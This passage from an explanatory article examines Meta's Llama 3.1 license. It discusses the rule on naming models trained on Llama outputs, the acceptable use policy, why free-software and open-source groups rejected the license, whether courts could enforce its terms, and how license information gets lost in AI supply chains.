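The license label is also doubtful. DeepSeek's repository is tagged with the MIT License, a permissive open-source license. DeepSeek's model card for R1 applies that license to the weights but adds that the 8B model comes from one "originally licensed" under Llama 3.1's terms. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, called the MIT label odd and was not sure it was compatible with Meta's license. His doubt seems justified, since DeepSeek can license its own changes but cannot release others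 from Meta's conditions on the underlying weights.

Other companies that distribute the model have been more careful. NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* lists the Llama 3.1 license alongside the MIT License and adds "Built with Llama", and Unsloth AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* has the Llama 3.1 tag instead of the MIT one. Both kept DeepSeek's name for the model. License tags on Hugging Face are generally weak evidence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that only 4.2% included a complete license text.

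SmolLM2 is the closest match to the developer with 100,000 answers. Ben Allal and colleagues used the 405B model to generate a million three-turn conversations, which they included in the data for tuning SmolLM2 to follow instructions. They trained SmolLM2 from scratch, so it contains none of Llama's weights. It therefore needs no notice, and nothing in Meta's license prevents Hugging Face from releasing it under Apache 2.0, as Willison's *SmolLM2* reported it did. But Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 1.7B* calls the tuned version "SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct". By Meta's reading of the rule, that name should start with "Llama", unless Hugging Face has a separate agreement with Meta.

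The untuned base model is a harder case, because Llama 3.1 only helped to select its mathematics data. Developers had selected the educational web pages and computer code in the training data using classifiers trained on ratings from the earlier Llama 3 70B, which is still subject to the output-training ban. If selecting data counts as improving a model, the ban would apply to that part of the work.

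## How developers, lawyers and open-source groups judged the terms

Willison welcomed the revision on launch day and was reassured that Meta had cleared up the uncertainty about training models on Llama's outputs. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, was troubled by the new question of what developers must call the resulting models.

In Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, Lambert called the license "decent" compared with Llama 3's. He thought the earlier terms had worked against Meta's aim of spreading the Llama name, because they blocked synthetic data, one of the main ways to spread it. The new license removed that obstacle, but Lambert argued that Meta was trying to absorb the whole open-model community's work into its brand. He expected many people to train on the 405B's answers because it would cost much less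 than most laboratories' APIs, and every model they published would have to be called Llama. For synthetic data without license restrictions, he still preferred Nvidia's Nemotron 340B.

Lambert also noted that most companies that build on open models never publish the results, so the naming rule doesn't affect them. He expected most of those that do publish to comply, since a name isn't worth the legal risk, and individuals to take the change as permission to do as they liked. He compared the situation with OpenAI's ban on training competing models, which many companies had ignored. He wrote that only the Chinese company ByteDance had faced any judgement for doing so. Companies have complied less than he predicted. DeepSeek and Hugging Face, both companies, did not put "Llama" first in the model names discussed above.

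### Two claims to check against the text

Lambert wondered how Meta could let users own their outputs and then restrict what they name a dataset. But Section 5.b doesn't mention outputs, so the license doesn't give users ownership of them, and the naming rule applies to AI models rather than datasets. It is still odd that Meta claims no ownership of text that Llama writes but controls the name of a model trained on it. A contract can do this in principle, since people can promise to label their own property in a certain way.

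Lambert also wrote that any derivative artifact, "including models and datasets", must come with the Llama 3.1 license, which could mislead someone who publishes data. He is right about fine-tuned models, but the text that Mitchell reproduced doesn't support him on datasets of Llama's answers. Section 1.b.i requires a copy of the agreement only "with any such Llama Materials", which don't include outputs. Attaching the license anyway does no harm, and it may alert users to the naming rule.

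### Objections to the acceptable use policy

Merlijn Sebrechts, another critic of the license, was more concerned about the Acceptable Use Policy. He objected that it rules out legitimate work in medicine, transport and computer security education, that its terms are vague, and that it is unclear which jurisdiction's law decides what is illegal.

The wording partly supports all three of his examples. The item on drugs covers "regulated/controlled substances" as well as illegal ones, and morphine is a controlled substance. Another item covers the operation of "transportation technologies", with no exception for a bus company that wants help running its fleet. A lecturer who has Llama write a simple virus for a class exercise is creating malicious code. Meta probably meant something narrower in each case. It lists all three as examples of dangerous or unlawful conduct, so a court might well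 excuse the hospital and the lecturer. But they would have to act on that reading without knowing whether Meta shares it.

Other developers also seem to find such licenses hard to interpret. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted online discussions about licensing by topic. Questions about what a license means made up 21.1% of the discussions on language models' pages, compared with 3.6% of those about ordinary open-source software.

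Meta answers part of the complaint about vagueness in its FAQ, which defines critical infrastructure and gives an example. The FAQ also defines disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleadingly presented information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". This makes the policy less clear, because the definition would include an honest mistake, while the AUP itself prohibits only intentional deception. The FAQ has no entry for controlled substances, transportation technologies or malicious code.

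A hospital could also send Meta a request, which Meta offers to consider case by case. But the FAQ gives no criteria or time limit, and a private answer to one hospital doesn't help others.

The license chooses California's law and courts, but a California judge would still have to decide whose drug laws or licensing rules apply. Section 1.b.iv refers only to "applicable laws and regulations". Adults in Canada may legally buy cannabis, for example, while US federal law prohibits it. A Canadian cannabis shop that uses Llama to answer customers' questions cannot tell from the AUP whether it is breaking the contract.

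Sebrechts also objected to the litigation clause. A newspaper that uses Llama in its newsroom might find that the model can reproduce its articles. If it sued Meta, or another company that publishes such outputs, for infringement, it would immediately lose the right to use Llama. Under Apache 2.0's milder clause, a licensee who brings a patent suit over the software loses only the patent rights granted with it. Meta's clause still lets licensees sue the company over matters unrelated to Llama. But a publisher with a possible copyright claim has a good reason not to build anything important on the model, and nothing in Meta's FAQ removes that concern.

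### Why free-software and open-source groups rejected the license

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a nonprofit, announced in January 2025 that the Llama 3.1 license "is not a free software license and you should not use it", as quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). Better drafting of the Acceptable Use Policy would not have satisfied the FSF.

The FSF counts software as free only if users may run it for any purpose ("freedom 0"), study and change it, and share it with or without their changes. Any list of forbidden uses violates freedom 0, however sensible the list. The FSF thinks legislation should deal with harmful uses, and it argued that Meta's license gives the company powers that belong to democratically elected governments. It took the same position in April 2026 on Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licenses that prohibit uses such as surveillance. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation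 Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported that the FSF called these licenses nonfree and unethical.

The FSF also complained that the Llama license does not address problems specific to machine learning. A programmer can study ordinary software by reading its source code, but a model's weights are just numbers and can't be read that way. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, FSF officials Kooyman and Siewicz argued that training data should be free too, and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. They presented this in February 2025 as work in progress, and left open whether using a model without available training data could be morally justified. Llama would fail this standard even if Meta deleted the AUP, and Muse Glimmer would fail it despite its Apache license.

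The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the Open Source Definition, agreed with the FSF in 2025. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it said the license denies freedom 0, discriminates against some users (point 5 of the definition) and restricts fields of endeavour (point 6). The obvious problems are the 700 million user limit under point 5 and the AUP's restrictions on military and other uses under point 6.

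The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had objected to the same two parts of the Llama 2 license in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It accepted that Meta might want to limit Llama's use for competitive reasons, but not that Meta could then call the license open source. Its later statement adds that newer licenses exclude people in the European Union, a restriction that doesn't apply to Llama 3.1.

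Nothing on the OSI's list concerns training on outputs or naming models, so the July 2024 revision could not have changed the OSI's verdict. In *Case-in-Point*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one participant thought the new license was so similar to Llama 2's that there was little point in repeating the argument.

Meta describes the license differently in different places. In its FAQ, it answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" with neither yes nor no, calling the license a "bespoke commercial license". The Llama home page, as quoted by a Slashdot commenter in January 2025, advertised "open-source AI models you can fine-tune, distill and deploy anywhere". The FAQ is more accurate. Points 5 and 6 of the OSI's definition concern who may use a work and for what, and those questions make as much sense for weights as for code. This weakens a possible defense of the home page, that the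 OSI wrote its definition for source code, which the forum participant guessed Zuckerberg might believe. Lambert, who was enthusiastic about the model, judged the license "closer to freeware than open-source".

### Whether Meta could enforce its terms

A developer who breaks the naming rule has little to fear if no court would enforce it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts applying US law would enforce many such terms.

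A software license usually gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement. The license grants that permission, and someone who breaks its conditions can lose it. A US appeals court upheld this reasoning for open-source licenses in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But the owner can sue for infringement only over conditions tied to the copyright. If someone breaks other promises in the license, the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

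Henderson and Lemley argue that the two things Meta most wants to control, weights and outputs, are probably not copyrightable. US copyright requires a human author, and under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance a model's developer is unlikely to count as the author of its outputs. The weights also come from an automated process. Even if a court found enough human authorship in them, they are functional, in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. A company could reply that its weights contain copyrighted training data, but AI companies tend to argue the opposite when authors sue them.

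Meta has ordinary copyrights in Llama's code and documentation, which are also part of the Llama Materials. These copyrights may not help Meta much, because anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software that runs them.

Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" would find it hard to deny agreeing. But as Henderson and Lemley put it, the terms don't "run with" Llama's output, so they don't bind a stranger who finds it online.

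Meta might lose a contract claim even against someone who agreed to the license. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that would duplicate copyright, a rule called preemption. US courts disagree about how far preemption goes, but some refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley consider terms that restrict competition the most vulnerable, because they can also be challenged under antitrust law and the doctrine of copyright misuse. They also doubt that such terms could be enforced through other laws, such as US laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks.

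The preemption argument is strongest against Meta's old output-training ban, which restricted what people did with text that perhaps nobody owns. It may be a weaker defence against the naming rule, which doesn't forbid copying. But Meta would have trouble showing what it lost when a developer left "Llama" out of a model's name. Trademark law would be little help, since a developer who leaves the name out isn't using Meta's mark.

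Termination has little effect on a model that contains no Llama weights, because the licensee has to delete only the Llama Materials. A developer who trained a Mistral model on Llama's answers could therefore lose the right to use Llama but probably keep the trained model. The naming rule also isn't among the sections that survive termination, although Meta could presumably still sue over an earlier breach.

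Henderson and Lemley discuss the July 2024 revision only in footnotes, one of which wrongly gives the new prefix as "Llama 3". In a table, they list section 5.b among the clauses that deal with ownership of outputs, which is also how Lambert read it. The same table includes Google's terms for Gemma, which state that Google "claims no rights in Outputs".

Courts do enforce licenses for software that people wrote. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages in 2024 for violations of the GPL, the FSF's best-known license. Henderson and Lemley's doubts concern model weights and outputs, so that ruling doesn't resolve them. The paper also cites their argument that terms of use are legally fragile.

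Meta's own enforcement record is modest. In March 2023 it sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies of the first Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests. In 2024 it cited the Llama 2 AUP to a US government agency as one of its safeguards against high-risk uses. Writing later that year, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, although they expected such cases. Like the FSF, they want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, but they regret that useful restrictions may fail along with anticompetitive ones.

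A website that hosts models can enforce a license without going to court. Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and its staff cited the license of the underlying project, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). It could presumably remove a misnamed Llama derivative on the same grounds. Sometimes developers fix a license conflict after being told about it. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned; developers confirmed 11 and fixed eight of them. Six of the confirmed cases involved AI-specific licenses such as Llama 2's.

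### How anyone would notice a breach

Meta has to know that a developer used Llama before it can complain. *Don't Trust the Label*, the July 2026 study of AI supply chains, suggests that this information often disappears. The researchers traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a Hugging Face model to a GitHub application. They took the links between datasets and models from Hugging Face's metadata, searched GitHub for code that loads the models, and recorded the license label at each step. They sorted the labels into seven categories, one of which combines Llama's license with other machine-learning licenses.

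In the 87,639 chains with a known license at every step, machine-learning licenses carried over in only 4.2% of the moves from model to application. In 77.9% of these moves, the application carried a permissive label such as MIT instead. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier audit by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a rate of 0.4% in a different sample.

Dropping the Llama license label does not necessarily breach Meta's terms. Programmers may release their own code under the MIT License even if it downloads and runs Llama, as long as they meet Meta's conditions for any Llama Materials they distribute. The study recorded licenses rather than model names and gave no separate figure for Llama, so it cannot show how often developers break the naming rule. It does establish that an application's license label does not reliably show whether Meta's terms apply.

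The naming rule covers models trained on Llama's answers, but most models' metadata on Hugging Face would not reveal such training. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 136,890 of 1,922,385 models there (7.1%) declared their training datasets in August 2025. Disclosure was better among models that people use. Of about 152,000 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of one that did, 26% could be linked to a dataset, counting datasets that an ancestor declared. A missing "Llama" prefix on a fine-tuned Llama is easier to spot, since 29.6% of all models declare the model they were built from.

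Technical detection is not much more developed. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found no viable methods for tracing where models or their outputs come from, and little infrastructure for identifying violations even when the source is known. The AUP gives an email address for reporting unlicensed uses, so Meta relies at least partly on tips.

Developers who document their work are therefore the most exposed to a complaint. Anyone can check SmolLM2's name against Meta's rule because Ben Allal and colleagues described in detail how they had used Llama. A developer who trained on the same conversations without disclosing it could choose almost any name with little risk of discovery.
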